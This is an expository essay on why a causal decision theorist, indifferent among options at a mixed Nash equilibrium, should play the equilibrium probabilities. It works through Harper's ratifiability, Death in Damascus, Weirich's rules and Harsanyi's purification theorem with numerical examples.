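# The indifference objection: why should a causal decision theorist play a mixed Nash equilibrium?

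## Why a mixed equilibrium leaves each player indifferent

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each person's outcome also depends on what other people choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. A pure strategy is one definite action in a game, such as showing heads. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among pure strategies with stated probabilities, for example by rolling a die. Its support is the set of pure strategies to which it gives a probability above zero. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. In some games every equilibrium is mixed.

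The indifference objection is aimed at causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected results, holding fixed one's probabilities for whatever the act cannot influence. According to the objection, CDT gives a player at a mixed equilibrium no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities, because every option she plays with positive probability has equally good expected results. That is awkward for game theorists, who usually describe players as ordinary maximizers of expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an act's possible outcomes.

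### A game with one equilibrium

Two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails at the same time. Row wins 3 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The table gives Row's winnings in units of utility. Column's winnings are the negatives of these, so the game is zero-sum.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 3 | −1 |
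| Row shows tails | −1 | 1 |

No pair of definite actions is stable. When the coins match, Column would have done better to switch, and when they differ, Row would.

Suppose that Column shows heads with probability q. Row then gets an average of 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 from heads and −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better for Row when q is above 1/3, and tails is better when q is below 1/3. At q = 1/3, each is worth 1/3. The table is symmetrical, so if Row shows heads with probability p, Column loses an average of 4p − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2p by showing tails, and these are equal at p = 1/3. In an equilibrium, both players must be indifferent. A player who strictly preferred one side would always show it. The other would then have a single best reply and always show that, but no pair of fixed choices is stable. So in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability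 1/3, and the game is worth 1/3 to Row.

Column's equilibrium probability of showing heads depends on Row's payoffs, and Row's depends on Column's. Suppose a bystander adds 2 to Row's prize when both show heads, without changing Column's payoffs. Row's expected payoff from heads is now 6q − 1, and Row is indifferent when q = 1/4, so Column shows heads less often than before. Row still shows heads with probability 1/3, despite the bigger prize, because Row's mix keeps Column indifferent and doesn't raise Row's own expected payoff.

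### The objection, premise by premise

*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper 1986) gives the causal expected utility of an act A, in a game where both players move at once, as U(A) = Σ P(B) · u(A, B), summed over the opponent's actions B. P(B) is the player's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, that the opponent will do B, and it stays the same whichever A the player is evaluating. If Row has credence q that Column shows heads, a mix that shows heads with probability p is worth p(4q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q) to Row.

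1. Row evaluates every option, mixtures included, with the same credences about Column, because Row's choice cannot influence Column's.
2. At the equilibrium Row's credence that Column will show heads matches Column's mix, so q = 1/3.
3. With q = 1/3, heads and tails are each worth 1/3, and so is every mixture of them, since p × 1/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = 1/3.
4. When several options tie for best, CDT permits each of them and requires none.

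Row may therefore roll a die and show heads on a one or a two, but may equally show heads every time or tails every time. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, writes from the position of a player who knows that the others are playing their parts: "I have no affirmative reason to play my part." Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, observes that if the prescribed mix is rational, then so is every move it might produce and any other lottery among those moves, yet the standard theory tells the player to adopt one particular lottery. Using a coin to break the tie only adds more tied options, as Zollman points out, because a coin of any bias would do as well as any other.

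The force of the objection depends on which conclusion one draws from Row's indifference. The weak conclusion is that CDT permits Row to mix as prescribed but does not require it. A game theorist can accept this, since equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating, and a player who deviates need not lose. The strong conclusion is that Row has no reason to assign credence 1/3 to Column's showing heads, which removes the grounds for predicting the equilibrium. Column is indifferent too, and so has no more reason to mix as prescribed than Row has. Even a small change in Row's credence breaks the tie. If it is 0.34, heads is worth 0.36 and tails 0.32, and CDT permits Row only to play heads every time. The economist John Harsanyi later set out to remove this instability.

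### McClennen's challenge

The philosopher Edward McClennen pressed the point longest. Harper describes McClennen's 1978 chapter on minimax theory and expected-utility reasoning as an argument that game theory is inconsistent with its own decision-theoretic foundations. McClennen returned to the subject in a 1989 talk, which he revised into *The theory of rationality for ideal games* (1992). According to Gibbard, McClennen accepted the usual solution of zero-sum games as correct, though strange, but denied that expected-utility reasoning could support it.

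In *Rational choice in the context of ideal games*, McClennen (2011) lists three conditions that theorists of two-person games traditionally impose. The players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality. Their preferences satisfy the expected-utility principle. And their choice among strategies depends strictly on their preferences over the outcomes, a condition he calls consequentialism. He notes that, under common knowledge, one player cannot have a conclusive reason that the other has no access to. Together, these conditions make a unique recommendation of 1/3 hard to justify. The recommendation needs a reason that both players can find, but consequentialism allows only reasons based on the outcomes, and the outcomes tie.

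McClennen concluded that choosing against nature calls for "parametric" rationality, which takes the circumstances as given, while choosing against another reasoner calls for a different, "strategic" kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who takes the opposite view. He holds that other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, like the weather, and that games need no special concept of rationality. Gibbard also rejects McClennen's division, and traces the trouble to choices that are evidence about things they cannot affect. If McClennen is right, the objection shows only that CDT is the wrong theory for games. Otherwise, whatever justifies the equilibrium must come from the players' beliefs.

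### Ties between definite actions

Randomizing is not the source of the difficulty. *Game Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a zero-sum game in which the same gap opens at an equilibrium of pure strategies. Row's winnings are these:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only pure-strategy equilibrium is R3 with C2. But R2 also gives Row 0 against C2, so if Row is sure that Column will play C2, Row may play either R2 or R3.

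Schwarz argues that common knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality does not enable Column to foresee R2 and punish it with C3. He then tries a better argument for avoiding R2. Suppose that rationality left Row free to play R2 or R3. Column could not be sure which Row would choose, and if he thought them equally likely he would play C3, which would be worth 1/2 to him on average against 0 for the alternatives. Row, working this out, would avoid R2. Schwarz finds this argument shaky too, because nothing forces Column to think R2 and R3 equally likely. Column prefers C3 only if his credence in R2 is above 1/3. If he is confident of R3, he can go on playing C2, and then Row loses nothing by playing R2. Schwarz concludes that the argument seems to need the further assumption that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. In games like this one, the tie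 between Row's options arises only because of the particular payoffs, whereas a mixed equilibrium always involves a tie between the options being mixed.

### Whether evidential decision theory does better

The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), which says that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. EDT replaces P(B) in the formula with P(B | A), the probability of Column's action given Row's. If Row does not regard the choice as evidence about Column's action, the two probabilities are equal, and EDT gives each of Row's actions the same expected utility as CDT does. Row's actions are then tied under EDT as well, so the objection applies to EDT too.

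Causal and evidential decision theory diverge when Column can predict Row well. Suppose that Column foresees the probability p that Row will show heads, but not the result of the die roll, and replies optimally. Column will then show whichever side leaves Row with less, so the news that Row will use p is worth the smaller of 4p − 1 and 1 − 2p to Row. Always showing heads and always showing tails are each worth −1 by this measure, and an even chance is worth 0. The value is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1/3, so an evidential decision theorist strictly prefers that mix to every other.

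A causal decision theorist can accept all these correlations and still be indifferent. Column's choice does not depend causally on Row's, so with a credence of 1/3 that Column shows heads, each p is still worth 1/3. Gibbard explains the difference with an arithmetic contest. Someone who adds slowly but reliably has won prizes of $58 and $67, and will receive the total only if they state it correctly. They can accept the conditional "if I am going to answer $130, the sum is $130", since their answers are always right. But answering $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking. Similarly, Row can accept "if I am going to use p, Column expects p" without believing that Column would have expected something else if Row had chosen differently. Zollman asks whether a player who does believe this thinks the opponent is psychic.

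EDT gives a player a reason to mix in the coin game by treating the player's choice as a sign of the opponent's, which singles out p = 1/3. In a game Harper gives, the same reasoning selects an option that is worse whatever the opponent does. Row's first option yields 3 or 0, depending on Column's move, and the second yields 10 or 2. Column's best reply to the first option gives Row 3, and his best reply to the second gives Row 2. A Row who expects best replies and follows EDT therefore takes the first option, because 3 is better news than 2.

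The advantage may also depend on Row lacking self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the philosopher Ellery Eells's defence of EDT, on which agents who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing more about a predictor from the act those attitudes produce. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, also argues that the two theories agree once an agent has enough self-knowledge. If Row has this self-knowledge, Column's probabilities are the same whatever Row does, and EDT again rates Row's options equally.

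### The appeal to security

An older reply doesn't involve a predictor. If Row shows heads with probability 1/3, Row's average payoff is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 when Column shows heads, and −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 when Column shows tails. Row's expected payoff is therefore 1/3 whatever Column does, and every other strategy has a lower worst-case expected payoff. Choosing the option with the best worst case is called the maximin rule, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a discipline, recommended it for zero-sum games in 1944. The rule guarantees only the average, so Row may still lose 1 once the die has been rolled.

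The safety of the mix carries no weight with an expected-utility maximizer who trusts their credences. In traditional decision theory, as Zollman puts it, "safety considerations do not have normative pull." Suppose Row has a credence of 1/2 that Column will show heads. Showing heads is then worth 1 and the safe mix only 1/3, so Row loses 2/3 in expected utility by mixing. If the credence is 1/3, showing heads every time is worth 1/3, the same as the mix, so Row gains nothing by mixing. If Row seriously suspects that Column will show tails, Row's credence in heads should be below 1/3, and the best choice is then to show tails without mixing.

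Getting from expected utility to security therefore requires an extra assumption. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, credit McClennen with noticing in 1976 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not supply it, and they propose an axiom that does. The axiom says that replacing two of the opponent's columns with a weighted average must never make the player worse off, and replacing two of the player's own rows with a weighted average must never make the player better off. In the coin game, averaging the columns with weights 1/3 and 2/3 turns every entry into 1/3, and so does averaging the rows, so the game must be worth 1/3 to Row. A Row with a credence of 1/2 in heads violates the axiom, because she values the original game at 1 and the game with averaged columns at only 1/3. Hart and colleagues add that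 valuing games in this way does not automatically justify playing maximin strategies.

*Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, an essay from an online forum, argues instead from mutual rationality. It reasons that a rational opponent who knows their own prospects will never settle for less than their safe strategy gives them. Row can therefore expect no more than 1/3 from any strategy, so the safe mix is at least as good as the rest. This does not break the tie, and the essay grants that a player may choose another strategy if sure that it does equally well.

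Security does give players who lack precise credences a reason to mix. Suppose that Row can say only that the probability of Column's heads lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over that range. Heads then scores −0.2, tails −0.4 and the equilibrium mix 1/3, which is the best score available. But such a player no longer maximizes expected utility, and Zollman raises a further difficulty. If the die selects heads, Row's valuation drops from 1/3 to −0.2, and Row would like to roll again.

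Poker players have a more practical reason for caution. Zollman recounts that when the professional Annie Duke played Erik Seidel, she found that he adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her play. She switched to a strategy that limited her greatest loss, and won. Duke's choices in one hand could affect what Seidel did in later ones, so a causal decision theorist can endorse her strategy. The objection concerns a single play, where the opponent has no chance to learn.

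Even where safety matters, it supports equilibrium play only in zero-sum games. With the bystander's bonus of 2 in place, Row's equilibrium mix still plays heads with probability 1/3 and still guarantees an average of 1/3, but Row could now guarantee 1/2 by playing heads with probability 1/4. The two mixes differ because the safest mix depends on Row's own payoffs, while the equilibrium mix depends on Column's. Caution can also hurt everyone. In an example of Schwarz's, two friends who cannot communicate each get 3 if they meet at one party, 2 if they meet at another and 0 if they miss each other. The safest plan is to go to the better party with probability 2/5, which guarantees an average of 1.2. If both friends follow it, each can expect only 1.2, less than the 2 they would each get by meeting at the worse party.

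## Whether a choice still looks best once it is made

Unlike maximin, Harper's approach ranks options by expected utility, but it adds the condition that an option must still look best to someone who has just chosen it. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, reports the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's advice to judge options from the standpoint you expect to have after choosing. Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if it looks best from that standpoint. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions.

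### Harper's test

Suppose a player settles on option A. The choice may be evidence about what the opponent will do, so the player's credence in each opposing action B becomes P(B | A). The player then uses these same credences to evaluate every alternative A′:

U_A(A′) = Σ P(B | A) · u(A′, B)

An option A is ratifiable if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every option A′, where U_A is causal expected utility calculated on the supposition that you have decided on A. Harper recommends choosing, from the ratifiable options, one with the highest ordinary causal expected utility.

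The test treats the choice as evidence about the opponent, but not as a cause of what the opponent does. Harper's formula therefore uses P(B | A) to evaluate both A and any alternative A′, whereas EDT would evaluate A′ with P(B | A′), as if a different choice came with a different opponent. In Harper's game where EDT selects an option that is worse whatever the opponent does, choosing that option is evidence of a reply that yields 3. The other option would yield 10 against the same reply, so the option EDT selects is not ratifiable.

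Suppose that in the coin game Column foresees the probability p that Row will show heads, and replies optimally. If p is above 1/3, Column shows tails. Once Row has settled on such a mix, Row is sure Column will show tails and would rather show tails for certain. If p is below 1/3, Column shows heads, and Row would rather show heads for certain. This rules out every mix except p = 1/3.

At p = 1/3 Column does equally well with either side, so Row cannot work out Column's reply. The mix is ratifiable only if Row's credence that Column will show heads, given that mix, is exactly 1/3. If it is 1/2, heads is worth 1 and the mix only 1/3, and Row has no ratifiable option. Harper's test shows why Row cannot settle on any other mix, but the equilibrium mix passes only if Row expects an indifferent Column to behave as the equilibrium prescribes. The argument therefore still needs a reason why an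 indifferent player would follow the equilibrium, though the player is now Column rather than Row. Harper mentions a manuscript in which he argues, against McClennen, that his rule can support commitment to equilibria like this one, where a player's best replies are tied, but the 1986 paper does not give the argument.

### Death in Damascus

Harper's main example comes from an old story. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the version that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because Death's appointment book had already listed Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death uses reliable predictions to fill in the book weeks ahead, and the man dies only if he is in the city listed.

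Let meeting Death be worth −100 and escaping 0. If the man decides to stay, he gains evidence that the book lists Damascus, so leaving looks better. Staying likewise looks better if he decides to leave, so neither option is ratifiable. Harper then lets the man toss a coin to decide, and assumes that Death can foresee the probabilities but not how the coin lands. An even chance of staying is worth −50 wherever Death looks, and it is ratifiable if the man thinks Death is equally likely to look in either city.

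That credence seems natural here because the two cities are alike. But suppose staying would let the man visit his mother, which adds 5 to both outcomes of staying.

| | Death looks in Damascus | Death looks in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays | −95 | 5 |
| Man leaves | 0 | −100 |

Harper keeps the even mix, which now guarantees −47.5. He reasons that the man would do worse with any other mix, because Death would look in Damascus if the man were more likely to stay, and in Aleppo if he were more likely to leave.

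Whether the even mix is ratifiable depends on what the man expects Death to do if he adopts it. Suppose his credence that Death will look in Damascus equals his own chance of staying there. At 1/2, staying is worth −45 and leaving −50, so he would rather stay. The two are worth the same only at a credence of 0.525, so the ratifiable chance of staying is also 0.525. The even mix is ratifiable only if he instead expects Death to respond to it by looking in Damascus with probability 0.525, which is Death's equilibrium strategy in the zero-sum game.

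In a problem of Reed Richter's, two partners each get 10 if both take the first option, 100 if they choose differently and −1,000 if both take the second. You expect your partner to do as you do. Harper extends this assumption to mixes, so you expect your partner to use the same probabilities as you. He finds that the ratifiable mix gives the first option a probability of 0.9244 and has an expected payoff of 16.8.

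In the coin game, the choice between these assumptions matters more. Column wants the coins to differ, so suppose that Row's credence that Column shows heads equals Row's own chance of showing tails. Heads and tails then tie for Row when Row shows tails with probability 1/3, so in the ratifiable mix Row shows heads with probability 2/3, twice the equilibrium probability.

Halpern proves that a ratifiable option always exists if two conditions hold. Randomizing must carry no penalty, and the agent's credences if she chooses a mix must be the weighted average of her credences if she chooses each act in it. The second condition fails, for example, when a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent is not going to take, but always uses the red box if it foresees that she will randomize. No option is then ratifiable, because an agent who settles on red would prefer blue, and one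 who settles on blue or on any mix would prefer red.

Harper's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that Death cannot foresee the toss. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that this spoils the story, since the point is that nobody can cheat Death. Suppose instead that Death foresees where the man will end up, even if he tosses a coin. Once the man has settled on the even mix, he is sure that Death will find him, so the mix is worth −100. But he still thinks Death is equally likely to look in either city, so simply staying seems to be worth −50. The mix is therefore not ratifiable, and Plommer shows that no other mix is either, in this problem and a large class of similar ones. Ratifiability can favour randomizing only against an opponent who cannot foresee the outcome.

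### Deliberation that ends in a tie

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which people revise their credences about what they will choose. Suppose the man in the original problem has credence 0.6 that he will stay in Damascus. He takes this as evidence that Death will look there, and so gives that credence 0.6 too. Staying is then worth −60 and leaving −40, so he begins to lean towards leaving. Armendt explains that the man's credences may swing back and forth if he adjusts them in separate steps, but will settle if the adjustments shrink suitably over time. They settle at 1/2, where staying and leaving are equally good and he has no reason to adjust further.

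Harper claims that a deliberator stuck at this point has become a chance device. If he had to choose at once, or chose on a whim, he would have an objective chance of 1/2 of staying, even without a coin. This would avoid the indifference objection, because his reasoning would leave him in the mix without his needing a reason to prefer it. But it assumes that his probabilities for each act when deliberation stalls are also his chances of performing them. A man who always breaks ties by staying put will certainly stay. If he knows this about himself, he should expect Death to have foreseen it, and the options are no longer tied.

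The philosopher James Joyce accepts much the same account of deliberation but draws a different conclusion from it. He compares someone who ignores the evidence in their own inclinations to a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at their face-down card, as Harper reports in a 2022 chapter, *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*. Joyce holds that once the man has used all this evidence, he may take any option with the highest expected utility. At the equilibrium, that means either city or any mix of the two. Armendt agrees that the man simply picks. On this view, the equilibrium probabilities are what the man should believe about his own choice, but they don't determine what he should choose. Harper concedes in the chapter that there "certainly is a tension" between individual rational choice and the demand for one particular mix.

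The equilibrium credences also have odd consequences. According to *Death in Damascus*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out to Joyce that an agent with these credences will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if it survives. Its credence of 1/2 in survival makes the ticket seem worth $5.50, although Death nearly always finds his victims. Harper's chapter describes a related objection by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Suppose the man has no coin and someone offers to lend him one for a small fee. He values the coin toss at −50, the same as all his other options, so under CDT he should refuse. If Death can foresee choices but not tosses, he gives up an even chance of escape by refusing.

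### Unique but weak

Gibbard describes the equilibrium mix as uniquely but weakly self-ratifying. It is uniquely so because a player who knowingly adopts any other mix will see a better option, and only weakly so because a player who adopts the equilibrium mix will see many other options that are just as good. Once Row has settled on 1/3, Row has no reason not to show heads instead, and would find one only after settling on heads.

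Gibbard gives an example of this pattern that involves no opponent. Imagine that smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless about smoking. People who give themselves a higher chance of smoking are therefore more likely to have the gene. For illustration, suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and smoking always causes cancer in carriers. Smoking is then the better choice if the probability of having the gene is below 1/10. If someone who gives themselves a chance r of smoking also has probability r of carrying the gene, only r = 1/10 is self-ratifying, and smoking and abstaining are then tied. Gibbard is unsure what to say about this case, and the only solution he sees is that there may be no ideally rational thing to do.

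Even if a player trusts the opponent to foresee their choice, it does not follow that a different choice would have changed what the opponent expected, as in Gibbard's arithmetic contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. If each reasons that driving straight on would have made the other swerve, both drive straight on and crash.

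Gibbard therefore separates two tests. The sound test compares A with each alternative while holding fixed the opponent's best reply to A. The unsound test lets the reply change, so each option is evaluated against the best reply to that option. Both tests select 1/3 in the coin game, but 1/3 is strictly better than the alternatives only under the unsound test, since Row's options tie under the sound one.

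### Weirich's rule for cases without a coin

Harper's rule gives no advice when no option is ratifiable. He calls such cases "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to offer no guidance in them. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that people can still choose well or badly when they cannot randomize or would be heavily penalized for it. Halpern adds that randomizing takes mental effort, and that if this effort counts even slightly against a player, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. It seems he should settle firmly on one city, though neither choice is ratifiable.

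Following Harper's rule can also lead to a bad choice when mixing is unavailable. In a problem of Skyrms's, a reliable predictor hides money under three shells. If he foresees that you will take the first, he puts ten cents there and nothing elsewhere. If he foresees the second, he puts $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he foresees the third, he puts $20 under it and $200 under the second. Without mixing, the first shell is the only ratifiable choice, so following Harper's rule gets you ten cents. Weirich says you should instead take the third shell and its $20. If mixing is allowed, a ratifiable mix of the second and third shells is worth about $73.

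Weirich's rule has two steps:

1. Discard every option that is *opposed*. Option X is opposed if some option Y would be better than X, supposing that you choose X, and no path of improvements leads from Y back to X. Each step on a path goes to an option at least as good as the last, on the supposition that you choose the last.
2. From the options that remain, take the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. With a reliable predictor, this is its payoff when the predictor foresees it.

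In the modified Damascus problem without a coin, leaving looks better if the man stays, and staying looks better if he leaves. Each option leads back to the other, so neither is opposed. If Death foresees the man's choice, staying is worth −95 and leaving is worth −100, so he should stay. EDT gives the same answer, but the rule does not reduce to EDT. In Harper's game, the option that yields 3 is opposed because another option yields 10 against the same reply, and no path leads from that option back to the first.

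Weirich grants that Harper's rule recommends the even mix in Damascus when randomizing is available, and finds the rule plausible in a wide range of cases. His own rule goes further than Harper's in the coin game. Suppose Row can use a die to show heads with probability 0, 1/6, 1/3 and so on, and Column foresees which mix Row chooses. The 1/3 mix is unopposed and is worth 1/3 to Row whatever Column does. Every other mix is worth 0 or less once Column replies to it, so Weirich's rule selects 1/3, even if Row has credence 1/2 that Column, when indifferent, will show heads. With that credence, heads looks better to Row than the mix, but Row may ignore this attraction because a path leads back from heads.

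Weirich's 1986 rule closes the gap that Harper left, but it relies on a comparison that Gibbard rejects. Its second step evaluates each option by its outcome given the other player's reply to it, and the first step does not always prevent the harm this can cause. In chicken, driving on and swerving are both unopposed, so the first step rules out neither. The second step then selects driving on, which has the better outcome when the other driver foresees it. Two drivers who each treat the other as a reliable predictor will therefore both drive on and crash. Weirich designed the rule for a single decision maker facing a predictor, and he took up games between reasoners in his 1998 book *Equilibrium and Rationality*.

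### Incentives that lead nowhere

In that book Weirich assumes that every choice situation has a rational option and every ideal game a solution. One chapter, *Reasons and Incentives* (1998), considers matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a match cannot randomize, and the opponent can replicate the player's reasoning. If the player is going to show heads, the opponent will anticipate this and show tails, which gives the player an incentive to show tails instead. But if the player were going to show tails, there would be the same kind of incentive to show heads. Weirich concludes that an incentive to switch is not a sufficient reason to switch when acting on it only creates another.

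The next chapter, *Strategic Equilibrium* (1998), builds a revised solution concept on this principle. In a strategic equilibrium no player has a *sufficient* incentive to switch, given what everyone does, and Weirich shows that all the games he treats have one. Peterson, in a review of Weirich's 2010 book *Collective Rationality*, notes that every ratifiable option passes the new test, but so do some options that aren't ratifiable. He doubts that the revision is necessary, since people might be able to make genuinely random choices without coins or dice. This ability would make equilibrium mixes available but wouldn't give anyone a reason to use them.

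In the coin game without dice, every pair of choices gives one player an incentive to switch, so the players could keep switching forever. Because Weirich's principle discounts such incentives, it appears to allow any of the four pairs, including the one in which Row shows heads, Column shows tails and Row loses 1. Row would have won 1 by showing tails instead. Weirich says that the futility of switching is cognitive rather than causal: Row would still have an incentive to pursue after switching, even if the switch itself would have brought a gain. Under CDT, Row should hold Column's choice fixed and take the gain. If Row declines it, Row has given up the comparison on which CDT rests, and the figure of 1/3 no longer plays any part in predicting what either player will do.

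## How an equilibrium can hold when nobody randomizes

A player can be unpredictable without rolling a die. In *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, Bellman and Blackwell (1949) found that neither player needs a mixed strategy in some simple versions of poker, because the hidden cards already make each player unpredictable to the other. The result surprised them, as one might expect the best strategy to be mixed in a game where players bluff some of the time.

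Their follow-up, *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), has an example that is easy to check. Players A and B each put 1 into the pot and receive a private number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A may fold and lose the 1, or bet a further amount, say 2. B may then fold or match the bet, in which case the higher number wins 3 from the other player. In the solution, A bets with any number above 1/4 and B matches with any number above 1/2. A bet with a number between 1/4 and 1/2 is a bluff, because it wins only if B folds. Even if B knows A's rule, B can infer only that one bet in three is a bluff.

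A is still indifferent when the cards replace the die. With any number below 1/2, folding loses 1. Betting wins 1 half the time and loses 3 half the time, so it also loses 1 on average. A therefore has no reason to bluff with the prescribed share of weak hands rather than with all of them or none.

### Harsanyi's private payoffs

In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed a way to remove the tie, and with it the instability of mixed equilibria. Players rarely know each other's payoffs exactly, and he modelled this uncertainty with a disturbed game, in which each player's payoffs vary slightly at random and only that player sees the variation.

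In the coin game, suppose that Row gets a private bonus of εa for showing heads and Column gets a private bonus of εb, where ε is a small positive number. The draws a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A negative draw turns the bonus into a penalty.

Heads is now worth 4q − 1 + εa to Row, and tails is still worth 1 − 2q. Row should therefore show heads when a ≥ (2 − 6q)/ε. By the same reasoning, Column should show heads when b ≥ (6p − 2)/ε. A draw exceeds a threshold t with probability (1 − t)/2, so in equilibrium:

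p = 1/2 − (1 − 3q)/ε

q = 1/2 − (3p − 1)/ε

With k = 3/ε, the solution is:

p = 1/3 + (1 + k)/(6(1 + k²))

q = 1/3 + (1 − k)/(6(1 + k²))

If ε is 0.3, Row shows heads with probability 0.351 and Column with probability 0.318. Row shows heads when its draw is above a threshold of about 0.297. If Row draws 0.5, heads is worth 0.424 and tails 0.363, so Row shows heads. If Row draws 0, heads is worth 0.274, so tails is better. Row is indifferent only if the draw falls exactly on the threshold, which has probability zero.

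The frequencies differ slightly from 1/3 because the bonuses alone would lead each player to show heads half the time, so each needs a small incentive to show tails more often. Column gives Row this incentive by showing heads slightly less than a third of the time, and Row gives it to Column by showing heads slightly more than a third. If ε is 0.03, Row shows heads with probability 0.335 and Column with probability 0.332. As ε approaches zero, both probabilities approach 1/3, and each player shows heads when their draw is in the top third of the possible range.

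Harsanyi proved a general theorem of this kind, now called the purification theorem. If the disturbances are independent and have continuous distributions, every *regular* equilibrium, mixed or pure, is the limit of pure-strategy equilibria of disturbed games as the disturbances shrink to zero. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. In almost all finite games every equilibrium is regular, meaning that payoffs picked at random would have zero chance of producing an exception.

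A causal decision theorist can accept this account, since nearly every player in the disturbed game has a single best act. But it gives nobody a reason to randomize. Zollman counts a player as mixing only if she chooses to be less certain about her own action than she could be, and no player in the disturbed game has a reason to do so.

### The need for accurate credences

Row's threshold is best only if Row is right about how often Column shows heads. If Row's credence is too far from 1/3, no bonus is large enough to affect the choice.

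| ε | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Row's credence must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.283 and 0.383 |
| 0.03 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.328 and 0.338 |

As the disturbances shrink, the frequencies move closer to 1/3, but smaller errors in a player's credence are enough to stop the draw from affecting the choice. With ε at 0.03, if Row's credence is 0.34, Row shows heads whatever the draw, just as in the original game. Harsanyi removes the ties, but he still assumes that each player has accurate credences about the other.

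*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) examines this sensitivity and calls an equilibrium state-robust if the strategies in use remain best replies when other people's behaviour changes slightly. A mixed equilibrium is state-robust only if the strategies in the mix have identical payoffs at every nearby state, as when two labels stand for equivalent ways of complying with a rule. The equilibrium in the coin game is not state-robust, because heads and tails are equally good only when q is exactly 1/3.

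The economist Ariel Rubinstein raised a related worry in 1991 about attributing apparently random choices to factors outside the model. If a manager's decisions depend on what the manager had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could alter them and make everyone else's expectations wrong. Rubinstein also found it hard to believe that deliberate choices depend on things that don't affect the chooser's payoffs. Harsanyi's bonuses avoid the second complaint because they are part of the payoffs, but the first still applies. With ε at 0.3, suppose all of Row's bonuses rise by 0.03 and Row's credence about Column stays the same. Row then shows heads 40% of the time. If Column learned of this, he would show tails whatever his own bonus.

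The bonuses must also be private. If Column could see Row's bonus, he would know which side Row would show. Correlation between the players' private information can also be a problem. In 1982 Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal described a game of matching pennies in which each player sees a private number that has no effect on the payoffs, and the first player's number is never larger than the second's. Each player could use the number to choose a side, but the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because no pair of rules for choosing leaves both players, at almost every number they might see, thinking that heads and tails are equally likely. An approximate result requires much less. In *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, Aumann, Katznelson, Radner and colleagues (1983) showed that, under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy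 with a pure one without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff.

### Equilibria that do not survive

Some equilibria disappear as soon as players have private payoffs. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose left, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing right is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But left *weakly dominates* right, because it is never worse and sometimes better. Now give each player a private bonus for choosing left, as in the coin game. At least half of the draws make left the better choice, even for a player who is sure the other will choose right. Each player must therefore expect the other to choose left at least half the time. If ε is below 1/2, this makes left better whatever the draw, so both choosing right is no longer an equilibrium, however small the disturbances are.

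Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, shows that the exceptions include types of game that economists often study. In one example, a seller knows which of two products would suit a buyer. Suppose the seller earns 5 from one product and 2 from the other. The buyer promises to follow a recommendation only if the seller publicly burns money equal to the profit on that product. The seller then makes nothing on either product, so recommending the right one is as good as any other policy. In one equilibrium the seller always does so, and the buyer gets the best possible result.

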